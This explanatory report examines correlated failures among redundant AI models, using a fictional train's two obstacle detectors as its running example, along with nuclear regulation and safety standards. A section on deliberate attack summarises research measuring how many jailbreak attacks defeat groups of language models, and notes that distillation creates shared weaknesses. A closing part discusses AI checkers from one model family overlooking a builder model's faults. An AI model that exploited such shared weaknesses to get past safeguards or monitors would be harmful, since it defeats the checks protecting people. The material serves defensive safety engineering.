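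The law models' vote scored about 10 points higher than the average model, which scored 74.6%, but 6 points lower than the best. If the models had failed independently at these accuracy levels, a majority of 15 would have been right about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to shared misconceptions, because the models that fail on a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That figure is hard to compare with the 60% from Helm because their paper gives no chance level for it. Also, if the figure measures the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, it is 100% whenever only one model fails.

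They also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 is closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same developer as Opus. They take this as a sign that shared competence matters more than shared lineage. But they did not correct for accuracy. Even if the models' errors were independent, Opus would agree with Gemini on about 79% of questions and with Sonnet on about 71%, because Gemini is right more often. The grouping is therefore poor evidence that two models from one developer have different blind spots.

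### Detectors

Missing labels in image data hide shared misses and inflate the count of shared wrong braking. If the people who label the footage overlook a pedestrian in the shadows, a detector that also overlooks her is not marked wrong, and one that finds her is recorded as raising a false alarm. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) concerns people missing from the original labels of such datasets. Even after a careful correction, experts who checked 200 images found two more pedestrians, which puts the share still missing at about 0.5%. That is good by the standards of the field, but it is five times the miss rate of the example train's detector, so an operator trying to count misses of 1 in 1,000 with such labels would mostly be measuring label errors.

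Measured overlap also depends on the unit of counting. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines overlap as the share of results in each image that every detector gets wrong, averaged over all images. An image with nothing in it counts as zero overlap. Nearly all footage from a working railway shows clear track, so almost any pair of detectors would appear to share few errors on this measure. A train operator should count overlap per obstacle, and count unnecessary braking on clear track separately.

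*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records which individual objects a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree on, and relates the disagreement to the objects' attributes. This can show an operator which objects a second sensor would detect when the first misses them. Objects that both detectors miss produce no disagreement, so finding them still requires labels from another source. The TIGARS project's test vehicle, a modified golf cart, similarly used lidar to measure the distance to an obstacle and a stereo camera to check the measurement. Bloomfield and colleagues say that judging how well this arrangement works would require a detailed analysis of how the two channels' failures correlate.

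*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, reports that all the detectors tested missed people standing with their legs together significantly more often than other people, and performed worst when the lower body was hidden. People waiting at a crossing often stand this way. A shared difficulty raises the joint miss rate, but a statistically significant effect can still be small. Suppose two detectors each miss 1.2 in 1,000 of the people who stand this way and 0.8 in 1,000 of the rest, the two groups are equally large, and the detectors' errors are independent within each group. The joint miss rate is then 1.04 in a million, compared with 1.00 in a million if posture made no difference.

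Counts of shared errors on safety-relevant images can be very small. Machida's 2019 tests included Belgian traffic signs, 45 of them stop signs. A neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine failed together on 1 of the 45, while three neural networks of different designs never did. With 45 signs, a count of zero is compatible with the three networks failing together on up to 6% of stop signs.

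### From examination questions to obstacles

Multiple-choice questions list the possible answers, but a system that encounters an obstacle has no such list. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 of their medical questions, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall must come from questions that are meaningless without options, such as one that begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Accuracy changed little on Chen's screened science questions, which suggests the same. Still, a model's exam score can differ greatly from its success rate on a task without listed options, and the overlap between two models' errors may differ too.

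The models may also have seen the questions before. Given only the answer options, the strongest medical models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions, and on average the models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct. Easy questions may be easier to reconstruct, so this isn't proof of memorisation. But to the extent that models have memorised the same public questions, they share right answers that they would not share on new material, and the examination understates how often they would fail together there. The obstacles that matter most to a railway are unusual ones, which are the least likely to be in training data.

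Error rates also differ: models that fail on 10% of questions mostly fail on moderately hard ones, while a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 misses only the hardest. The two student-program datasets showed that overlap can either grow or shrink as individual channels improve. No formula converts the 60% from Helm, or the 1.4% from the medical questions, into a beta factor for obstacle detectors.

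Examination results can still rebut a supplier's claim that two models will fail independently because different companies trained them. The supplier has to explain why that was not true of the models in these tests. To get a figure for a safety case, the operator has to count how often both models miss the same obstacle, using obstacles from railways like its own and images from the cameras it intends to fit.

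## Choosing what to make different

An operator has to decide how the second detector should differ from the first before both exist, so it can't yet count how often they fail together. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI from two international standards bodies, lists options. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents the list from the November 2022 draft, without trial results. The examples in the second column use the fictitious train.

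| Option in the draft | Example on the train | Trials described below that vary it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different teams | Two suppliers build the detectors | Language models from different developers |
| Separate labelling rules | Only one team labels half-hidden people as obstacles | None |
| Different problem formulations | One detector looks for obstacles, the other for clear track | None |
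| Different training data | Footage from two railways | Digit classifiers, under attack only |
| Diverse hardware | Processors from two manufacturers | None |
| Diverse sensing | A camera and a radar | None |
| Diverse self-checks | One check uses a model's own confidence, another its agreement with other models | Rail-track detectors |
| Different AI technology | A neural network and a random forest | Traffic signs, rail tracks and digits, mostly with different kinds of neural network |

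Most of the trials therefore concern architecture, which is one of the easier things to change. The options in the "None" rows, which have no trials, may still be effective, and some may be the most useful for a train.

### Random seed and architecture

The easiest way to produce a different network is to run the same training again with another random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training images. The two networks may disagree on borderline images. But if the training images include no snow at night, neither network can learn what an obstacle looks like in those conditions.

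Networks with different architectures process images differently, but they can still make many of the same errors. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) trained three well-known architectures on the same photographs of German traffic signs and tested them on 12,630 others. The networks were right on 96.0%, 93.0% and 92.1% of the images. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of shared errors by the number the weaker network made. The average was 0.37, whereas networks with these accuracies and independent errors would average about 0.05.

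Changing the whole technology may not help either. In Machida's digit test, three neural networks of different designs shared fewer errors than a group of one neural network and two older methods. The older methods were much less accurate, and a model that makes more errors has more chances to share them.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Different architectures can still be useful if their disagreement reveals a bad prediction. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a study from HTW Berlin, tested this with three networks that marked the pixels of the track the train would follow, a task that an obstacle detector depends on. All three learned from the same training images and received the same camera input, and one was deliberately small.

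Each network had a confidence score based on how clearly it separated track from background. These scores were a poor warning of bad predictions. In one dark tunnel, a network found no track but had a confidence of 1.0. Across the test images, individual scores stayed above about 0.5 even when the prediction was useless.

The researchers therefore adjusted the score:

1. A majority vote decides whether each pixel is track, and the combined picture gets its own confidence score.
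2. For each pair of networks, the system divides the area that both mark as track by the area that at least one marks. The result is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they mark entirely different areas.
3. The system multiplies the confidence score by the average of the three pairwise results.
4. If the product falls below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.56, the train slows down or stops.

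Suppose the combined picture has a confidence of 0.95, but one network has followed a different track. The pairwise results might be 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.57. The adjusted confidence is then 0.54 and the train slows down, whereas it would have continued with the unadjusted score.

The pixel vote was more accurate than the best of the three networks on 32% of the 2,328 test images, and more accurate than the middle one on almost 85%. It was less accurate than the worst network on only 13 images, and by very little. The adjusted scores also followed the actual quality of the predictions more closely than the individual scores did, and usually erred on the cautious side.

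These results probably overstate how well the method works. The test images were mostly simple and came from a Norwegian line that also supplied training images, and the researchers used them to choose the threshold. Raising the threshold improved the average quality of the accepted predictions only slightly. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* also reports no significance tests, and its accuracy measure does not distinguish a ragged edge from a dangerous error.

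Checking for agreement also cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make. If all three follow the wrong branch at a set of points, the pairwise results are close to 1 and the confidence stays high.

### Restoring models while they run

A model can also deteriorate during use, for example when a memory fault or an intruder changes its weights. Wen and colleagues propose "rejuvenation", which means reloading the models one at a time from a protected copy at fixed intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. They first calculated its effect from the traffic-sign results, assuming that a sound network becomes compromised after 1,523 seconds on average and that the system reloads one network every 300 seconds.

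| System | Reliability without periodic restoration | With periodic restoration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two networks that must agree | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Majority of three networks | 90.3% | 95.3% |

One network with periodic restoration does better here than three without it. Two networks do better than three because the pair can skip a decision when they disagree, and a skipped decision doesn't count as a failure. Wen and colleagues note that this advantage disappears where skipping is unsafe.

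The three-network figures also look too high. For networks in sound condition, the formulas give 97.7% reliability for two and 98.9% for three. But a majority of three is wrong whenever any two members are wrong together, so it can't fail less often than a pair that fails only when both members are wrong together. An older formula quoted in the same paper gives 94.7% for three, which would increase the pair's lead.

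Wen and colleagues then tested periodic restoration in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated car had three object detectors and drove each of eight routes five times with restoration and five times without. Each run lasted about 30 seconds. Artificial faults corrupted the detectors' weights, compromising a detector after 8 seconds on average.

Without periodic restoration, the car collided with another vehicle in 33 of 40 runs. With one detector reloaded every 3 seconds, it had no collisions in 40 runs. On one route, the researchers also tried longer intervals:

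| Interval between reloads | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| 5 seconds | 1 of 5 |
| 7 seconds | 2 of 5 |
| 9 seconds | 3 of 5 |
| No periodic reloads | 4 of 5 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is evidence for restoration rather than for diversity. The three detectors were different sizes of one model, YOLOv5, and no run used one detector alone for comparison. The faults were random damage, which reloading repairs, but reloading can't remove a blind spot from training because the protected copy has it too.

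When the detectors disagreed, the system produced no output and the car kept the same speed and steering. A train that brakes when its detectors disagree might have avoided some of these collisions, even with damaged detectors.

### Different developers

Hiring two teams changes many things at once, so its effect is hard to isolate. In an early example, *Model Fusion* (Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues, 2018) combined three independently designed steering networks. All three used data from the same self-driving competition, so their training data was not separate.

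The evidence is better for language models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, gave 12 models true-or-false statements made from medical examination questions. They used the Gaussian copula mentioned earlier to estimate the correlation between each pair's errors, which was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same developer and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different developers.

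These correlations imply different rates of joint failure. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of statements. Both would be wrong on about 12% of statements with a correlation of 0.75, about 8% with a correlation of 0.45, and 4% if their errors were independent. In this example, changing the developer would therefore remove about half of the joint errors in excess of the 4% expected under independence.

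The benefit of using a second developer was smaller on general examination questions, where the correlation was about 0.8 within one developer's models and 0.6 to 0.7 across developers. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the correlation averaged 0.90 across all pairs. A second developer is therefore worth having for some tasks but nearly useless for others. In a regression on the Helm data, Kim and colleagues likewise found that a shared company made only a small difference.

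### Data, labels, sensors and the question asked

Training detectors on different data should help where one detector's footage lacks something that another's includes. But independent datasets are hard to obtain in rail because little labelled footage exists. The HTW Berlin team took 8,500 of its 15,519 images from RailSem19, a free dataset widely used by researchers, and two suppliers could easily start from the same images without knowing it.

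Shared labelling rules can undo the benefit of separate footage. If both suppliers tell their staff to ignore people who are mostly hidden behind equipment, both detectors will learn to ignore them, however different the images are. Separate rules avoid this, but relabelling takes a lot of work. The Berlin team drew the track by hand in 7,019 images.

Using a second model that formulates the problem differently could help detect objects that nobody anticipated. A detector trained on a list of obstacle types may miss a fallen tree if the list doesn't include trees. A second model that marks visible track might show a gap where the tree lies, without having to recognise the tree. It would probably also show a gap where fresh snow covers the track, so the operator should expect more unnecessary stops.

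A second type of sensor is useful when the first receives too little information, as when low sun blinds a camera. Machida's formulas and the separate difficulty functions for camera and radar, described earlier, make a strong theoretical case for adding one, but measurements are lacking. The Berlin study lists other sensors and separate training datasets as its next steps.

Running the models on different processors protects against hardware faults, as on the overheated Airbus, but not against a weakness that both models learned in training.

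### A channel without AI

Egawa and Mariani describe three arrangements in the TR 5469 draft. In the first, a back-up built without AI takes over when the system detects unsafe conditions. It may be as simple as a safe "null action". In the second, a supervisor restricts the AI to a range of actions known to be safe. The third uses several AI models with a voter, and is for cases where neither of the first two is available.

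On this reading, an operator whose train can safely stop should first ask whether a simple channel can determine when to stop it. *Perception Simplex* applies the idea to cars, using a classical lidar program to guard against obstacles that neural networks miss.

With this option, the second channel uses a different method, a different sensor and usually no training data. If its program is simple enough, the argument from possible perfection described earlier also applies. But like the simple radar checker, it is likely to cause more wrong stops.

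### Comparing compressed outputs

Buyers of language models often cannot see how a model was built. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore uses only the text two models produce to estimate how different the models are. The method relies on compression programs, which save space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately.

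Let *C*(*x*) be the compressed size of text *x*, and *C*(*xy*) the compressed size of the two texts joined together. The distance between them is

[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Suppose two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. If they compress to 1,300 bytes together, the distance is (1,300 − 1,000)/1,200 = 0.25. If they compress to 1,800 bytes together, the distance is 0.67, and the answers have much less in common.

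Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then shuffled the bytes in every answer and measured the distances again, so that they could remove the part of each distance that came only from how often certain characters appear and keep the part that depends on their order. Finally, they gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks and measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer, after correcting for chance.

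The corrected measure of shared error fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most dissimilar, a 48% drop. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help identify pairs with fewer shared errors, since the values at the two ends of the scale were 0.141 and 0.139. The scrambling step also mattered, because a larger raw compression distance was mildly associated with more shared errors.

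The 48% figure overstates the method's precision. It compares averages at the two extremes without adjusting for how capable the models are. After adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and shared error was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Dissimilarity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank (−0.22 squared). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four.

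A buyer could use this method to shorten a list of candidates, and should then count joint errors on its own task. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models produces a better set. Their method also needs long stretches of free text, which an obstacle detector doesn't produce.

### Choosing the model that adds most

Turkmen and colleagues start instead from the answers to graded questions. Their method begins with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most further information about the right answer, given the models already in the set. This information is called mutual information and is measured in bits. One bit settles a true-or-false question if both answers are equally likely.

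Suppose model A is right on 80% of statements. Its answer then provides 0.28 bits of information. The operator can add B, which is also right on 80% but always gives the same answer as A, or C, which is right on only 70% but makes errors independently of A's. Adding B leaves the total at 0.28 bits. Adding C raises it to 0.35, so an operator using this method would choose C.

Pairing A with C helps show when to doubt an answer, but it doesn't make the pair's best guess more accurate. When the two disagree, A is still more likely to be right, so the system should always follow A, which is right 80% of the time. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time, but when they disagree, A is right only 63% of the time. A system with a safe state can therefore stop when they disagree, while one that always has to answer gains nothing until it has a third model.

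In the medical test, a set of five models chosen by this method was wrong on 16.3% of statements, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The set chosen by this method included models from four developers, whereas picking by accuracy selected four OpenAI models in succession. On general examination questions, a set of six chosen the same way was wrong on 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

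Both improvements are small. The best single medical model had an error rate of 16.9% in one representative run, so adding four more models improved on it by less than one percentage point. Adding models can also increase the error. It rose to about 17.1% with all 13 models in the general examination test, because the method has to learn what each combination of answers means and most of the 8,192 possible combinations occurred rarely or never.

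### When a weaker model helps

A simpler rule is to choose accurate models whose answers differ. Turkmen and colleagues tested a version that rewards accuracy and penalises similarity to the models already chosen. It did worse than picking by accuracy alone, with an error rate of about 17.3% in the medical test. Its third choice was GPT-4.1-nano, which is right on 66.8% of statements, whereas the information-based method selected Qwen3-235B, which is right on 77.4%.

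Choosing models by penalizing agreement fails because good models agree mostly when they are both right. The rule therefore partly penalizes accuracy, and it makes a poor model look desirable because that model makes errors the others don't.

The same thing can happen with obstacle detectors on trains. Suppose detector A misses 100 of 100,000 obstacles, and the operator can pair it with B, C or D. The train brakes if either detector in the pair detects an obstacle.

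| Second detector | Its own misses | Obstacles that both miss | Share of all missed obstacles on which the two disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, as good as A and from the same family | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| C, weaker, with a radar | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| D, weaker, with a camera and another architecture | 1,000 | 70 | 93% |

Pairing A with C is five times safer than pairing it with B, even though C alone is ten times worse than B. D alone is exactly as weak as C, but pairing A with D is less safe than pairing it with B, because D also misses most of the obstacles that A misses. A rule that rewards disagreement would still prefer D to B because of the 930 obstacles that only D misses, even though those disagreements don't make the train safer.

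How well the second detector prevents missed obstacles depends on the share of A's misses that it also misses. Its overall miss rate matters only if A fails completely and the train has to rely on it alone, though its wrong stops matter in either case.

If the models vote instead, a weak model can cast the deciding vote for a wrong answer when the two better ones disagree. It can also correct an error, as the small network in the Berlin study may have done on some of the images where the vote beat the best single network.

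### Deliberate attack

The failure rates discussed so far are for inputs that arise by accident. An attacker searches for inputs that make a model fail, so two detectors that rarely miss the same obstacle in normal service may still share a weakness that one attack can exploit.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure this by counting the different attacks needed to defeat a given share of a group of models, then dividing that count by the number of models. For a group of eight, the result is 1/8 if one attack defeats them all and 1 if every model needs its own.

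One experiment compared three groups of small classifiers for handwritten digits. Models in the first group differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in how they were trained and which parts of the data they used, and those in the third had different architectures as well. The third group took substantially more attacks to defeat than the other two. However, its models were also more accurate, at 99.2% on average compared with 98.0% and 98.3%, and a group takes more attacks to defeat when its models are individually harder to defeat. Diversity may therefore explain only part of the result.

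Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can reduce the protection. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied digit classifiers on one teacher's answers, it took fewer attacks to defeat 85% of them, although each classifier was about as hard to defeat as before. They then trained groups of language models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. An attack succeeded if a model gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused.

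| Average number of attacks needed to defeat every model | Six models, mostly from one family | Eight models from five developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs | 1.73 | 3.82 |

Some of this decline may come from the extra training, which can weaken a model's safeguards whoever the teacher is. In a separate group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the group measure fell by 15.0%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take the larger drop in the group measure as a sign that the models acquired common weaknesses. Giving each model a different teacher would test this more directly.

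The number of attacks matters most for a mixed fleet, where an attacker needs one for each kind of train. If a single train has two detectors and brakes when either sees an obstacle, an attacker who wants to hide the obstacle must defeat both with the same input at the same moment, so a separate attack for each detector is not enough. But an attacker who only wants to stop the train has an easier task than on a train with one detector, because fooling either detector is enough.

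An operator that wants two detectors to resist the same attack should ask each supplier which other models' outputs it used in training, because two companies that have never worked together may have trained on outputs from the same model.

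## Writing the safety case and counting its cost

After choosing two detectors, the train's operator has to persuade an assessor that the pair is safe enough for its railway. It must show that the detectors seldom miss the same obstacle, and that this will still be true after the next software update. Both points are hard to prove, and new evidence costs money each time a supplier changes a model.

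### What the operator has to claim

Suppose the operator wants to claim that the pair misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000 under the one-out-of-two rule. Its argument needs four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could turn out false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 | Tests on recordings that neither supplier has used | The recordings contain no snow |
| Both detectors miss the same obstacle at most once in 10,000 | A count of joint misses, and reasons to expect few | Both suppliers trained on the same footage |
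| The combiner passes on every braking request | Tests of every combination of its inputs | It treats a missing answer as clear track |
| The detectors stay separate after updates | Contract terms, audits and new joint tests | Both suppliers move to the same base model |

The claim about joint misses matters most. If the operator could prove that claim directly, it would need each detector's own miss rate mainly for periods when the other is out of service.

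The combiner is the easiest part to check. Each detector can signal "brake", "clear" or nothing, so a combiner for two detectors has nine possible inputs, and an engineer can test all of them in minutes. Nine tests are enough only if the combiner has no memory. If its output depends on the last ten pairs of signals, there are about 3.5 billion sequences to test.

Doubts about the separate claims also add up. An operator that is 95% confident in each of the four claims may be only 80% confident that all four are true.

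### How many obstacles a test needs

Under the 3/*n* rule given earlier, supporting a claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 obstacles without a miss, and a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million. The example railway encounters 1,000 obstacles a year, so collecting them in service would take about 3 years for the first claim and 3,000 for the second. Testing with recorded or staged obstacles is quicker, but the operator then has to argue that they are as difficult as real ones.

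A detector also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that really misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A test that allows some misses has to be longer:

| Misses in the test | Obstacles needed to support 1 in 1,000 | Obstacles needed to support 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
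| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

The operator should choose a row before the test starts, because extending the test each time the detector fails gives a poor detector several chances to pass.

The result applies to one version of the model. If a supplier updates its detector every three months, each version encounters about 250 obstacles in service, and even detecting all of them supports a claimed failure rate of only about 1 in 80. The operator can try to reuse evidence from the old version by arguing that the new one is at least as good, but it then needs evidence for that claim.

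### Why tests of separate channels save so little

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1991) covers systems that must have a chance of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. A system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

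Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs and estimated how long it would take to find the last bug that needed fixing. The estimates ranged from 19 to 66 years, on the generous assumptions that the program handles one input a minute in service and that tests run 1,000 times faster.

The safety argument for using several versions with a vote depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail on one execution in a million and run once a second. If they fail independently, a majority vote has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in any given hour, and a developer can support that figure with modest tests of each version. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the hourly failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1%.

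Their argument then takes three steps:

1. A majority vote fails whenever two versions fail together, so the system can't be more reliable than its worst pair.
2. If the system's failure rate has to be below 1 in a billion, every pair's joint failure rate has to be below 1 in a billion too.
3. Measuring so low a joint rate takes as long as testing the whole system as a single unit, so the separate tests have saved nothing.

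A long test without joint failures can also mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. A 100-year test has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and that result might convince a developer that the versions are independent. On Butler and Finelli's figures, the developer would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

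A formula for joint failure, such as the beta factor, does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to show that it holds at these very low rates. Experiments cannot confirm that it does, because the failures are too rare to observe, although they can refute the formula where failures are common enough to count.

The argument applies to claims that testing can't establish, but testing can establish some claims about trains. Showing a joint miss rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 obstacles without a joint miss, which is expensive but possible. Most railways can't test enough to show a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. For that, an operator has to rely on another kind of argument, such as the one from a simple channel that may be perfect, and on the assessor's willingness to accept it. Butler and Finelli saw only two choices for the most demanding systems: lower the reliability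 requirement or give up on proving it by experiment.

### US nuclear policy since 1993

US nuclear regulators took the second approach. The NRC set its policy on common failures of digital safety systems in a 1993 memorandum, SRM-SECY-93-087. Applicants had to assume that such a failure coincided with each accident in the plant's safety report, and work out the consequences under realistic conditions. They did not have to calculate the probability of the failure. If it could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a different function that would serve instead. The control room also needed separate displays and manual controls.

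In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076, 2022), NRC staff asked the commissioners to relax this policy. The staff thought the 1993 policy had worked, but it gave applicants no way to argue on the basis of risk that a highly safety-significant system didn't need a diverse automatic back-up. Design processes and plant risk models had matured enough to allow such arguments.

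However, the staff did not accept that anyone could confidently calculate the probability of a common digital failure, so they said they could not approve a numerical argument that good design had made such a failure less likely in a system of high safety significance. An applicant could instead do a "bounding assessment", which means assigning the failure a pessimistic probability and checking whether the added risk to the plant is still small.

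On the train, the most pessimistic assumption is that detector B misses everything that detector A misses. The pair then misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If fences and speed limits keep the risk acceptable at that rate, the operator doesn't need to estimate how much the detectors' misses overlap, but it also has little safety reason to buy the second detector.

The Commission approved the proposal in May 2023, with edits that appear in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*. The staff had written that an assessment "may" show that each failure is preventable, manageable or of low risk, and the Commission made the policy stricter by changing "may" to "must". It also loosened the policy by letting applicants propose an alternative to the separate control-room displays and controls if the plant is equally safe. The industry had asked for flexibility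 on this point, but the staff had resisted because, without separate controls, a digital failure could leave operators unable to act.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision, tells the agency's reviewers how to apply the policy. An applicant can use one or more of several routes. Although the guidance concerns reactors, the last column applies each route to the example train.

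| Route | What the applicant has to show | On the train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity inside the system | Each part can do the job alone, and the parts share no component or tool whose failure could disable both | Hard to show if both suppliers used the same labelling software |
| Testing | Correct results for every combination and sequence of inputs | Possible for a simple combiner, impossible for a detector |
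| Another method | A technical basis for the method and a way to demonstrate that it works | An independent timer that applies the brake if a detector stops responding |
| Diverse back-up | A separate system or a person can act in time and is unlikely to fail from the same cause | A radar checker, or a driver with enough warning |
| Tolerable consequences | The plant stays within its limits even if the failure happens | A train slow enough to do little damage |
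| Low risk | The failure adds little to the plant's overall risk | A line with very few obstacles |

No model that works from images can be tested on every possible input. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible images. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

The guidance also doesn't automatically give credit for diversity. An earlier NRC report contains a method for scoring how diverse two systems are, but the NRC warns its reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only basis for accepting a design. A supplier that offers a diversity score for two AI models should expect the same objection.

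One provision allows the diverse back-up to fall below the full standard for safety equipment, as long as it is good enough to do its job reliably under the conditions of the accident. The back-up may also be a system that the plant already has. This could save a buyer a lot of money. A train operator that applied this principle might fit a modest radar checker instead of paying for two top-grade detectors.

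### Standards for trained models

Standards for trained models are less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), whose draft list of diversity options appeared earlier, notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It also warns that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

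ISO/IEC TS 22440, a set of technical specifications, is meant to go further. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

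ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D. A developer may split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to ASIL B if they are sufficiently independent. This can make each element cheaper to develop. But if two trained detectors turn out to miss the same objects, the car has two channels built to a lower standard, and neither compensates for the other.

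ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 to AI. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to write an assurance argument for each project. It also gives guidance on periodically re-evaluating that argument and on revalidating and reapproving a model after retraining, so a carmaker that follows it can't treat the safety case as finished when the car goes on sale.

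In civil aviation, anyone who wants credit for using two different AI models usually can't measure how different they are, which has long been a problem with dissimilar programs too.

### One specification, one test set, one assessor

Much of the work in a safety case can serve both detectors, which saves money, but a mistake in the shared work can affect both.

Mistakes in a specification are especially likely to survive testing. Bishop describes a German experiment in which three teams wrote reactor shutdown programs from the same specification. The teams and testers found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 10 of those 12 remained, compared with 8 of the other 92. One would expect this if the tests were written from the same specification as the programs, because a program will pass a test that has the same omission.

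The test can also be wrong. In another reactor-shutdown experiment, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version, and the researchers ended up with programs they regarded as perfect. When they later compared these with newly debugged versions, they found that the "perfect" programs shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

Suppose the railway's test recordings contain no tunnels, although 1 obstacle in 1,000 is in a tunnel, where neither detector works. Both detectors miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 in the test, but about 11 times in 10,000 in service. Testing on more recordings from the same collection would make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

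A second assessor may notice such a gap, but only if they form a separate opinion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to reach their own judgement before seeing it. For the same reason, a railway's second assessor should read the first assessor's report only after listing the conditions that the recordings ought to contain.

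### When one model builds, checks and tests

AI models increasingly do the assurance work as well. Ghanem, writing about software security, describes a "builder" that writes code, a "defender" that reviews and protects it, and a "breaker" that looks for ways to attack it. If all three come from one model family, they may apply similar criteria for correct code. The defender may then tend to overlook the mistakes that the builder tends to make, and the breaker may tend not to test for them.

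Established rules for independent checking don't prevent this. The IEEE standard for verification, which Ghanem discusses, requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The checking organisation can meet all three conditions and still license the same model as the developer.

Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of builder and checker. The measure, ρ, is the checker's miss rate on the builder's own faults divided by its miss rate on faults planted by someone else:

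- ρ = 1 means that the checker is equally good at finding both kinds.
- ρ above 1 means that the builder's own faults are more likely to escape.
- ρ below 1 means that the checker is especially good at finding this builder's faults.

Suppose a model writes software for the train and leaves a fault in 4% of modules. A second model misses 20% of planted faults but 50% of the first model's own faults, so ρ is 50% / 20% = 2.5. If the two models failed independently, faults would escape in 4% × 20% = 0.8% of modules. In fact they escape in 4% × 50% = 2%.

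A high ρ doesn't prove that the two models work alike, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The operator could test this by giving the builder's faults to a checker from another family. If that checker also misses half of them, the faults are probably just hard to find.

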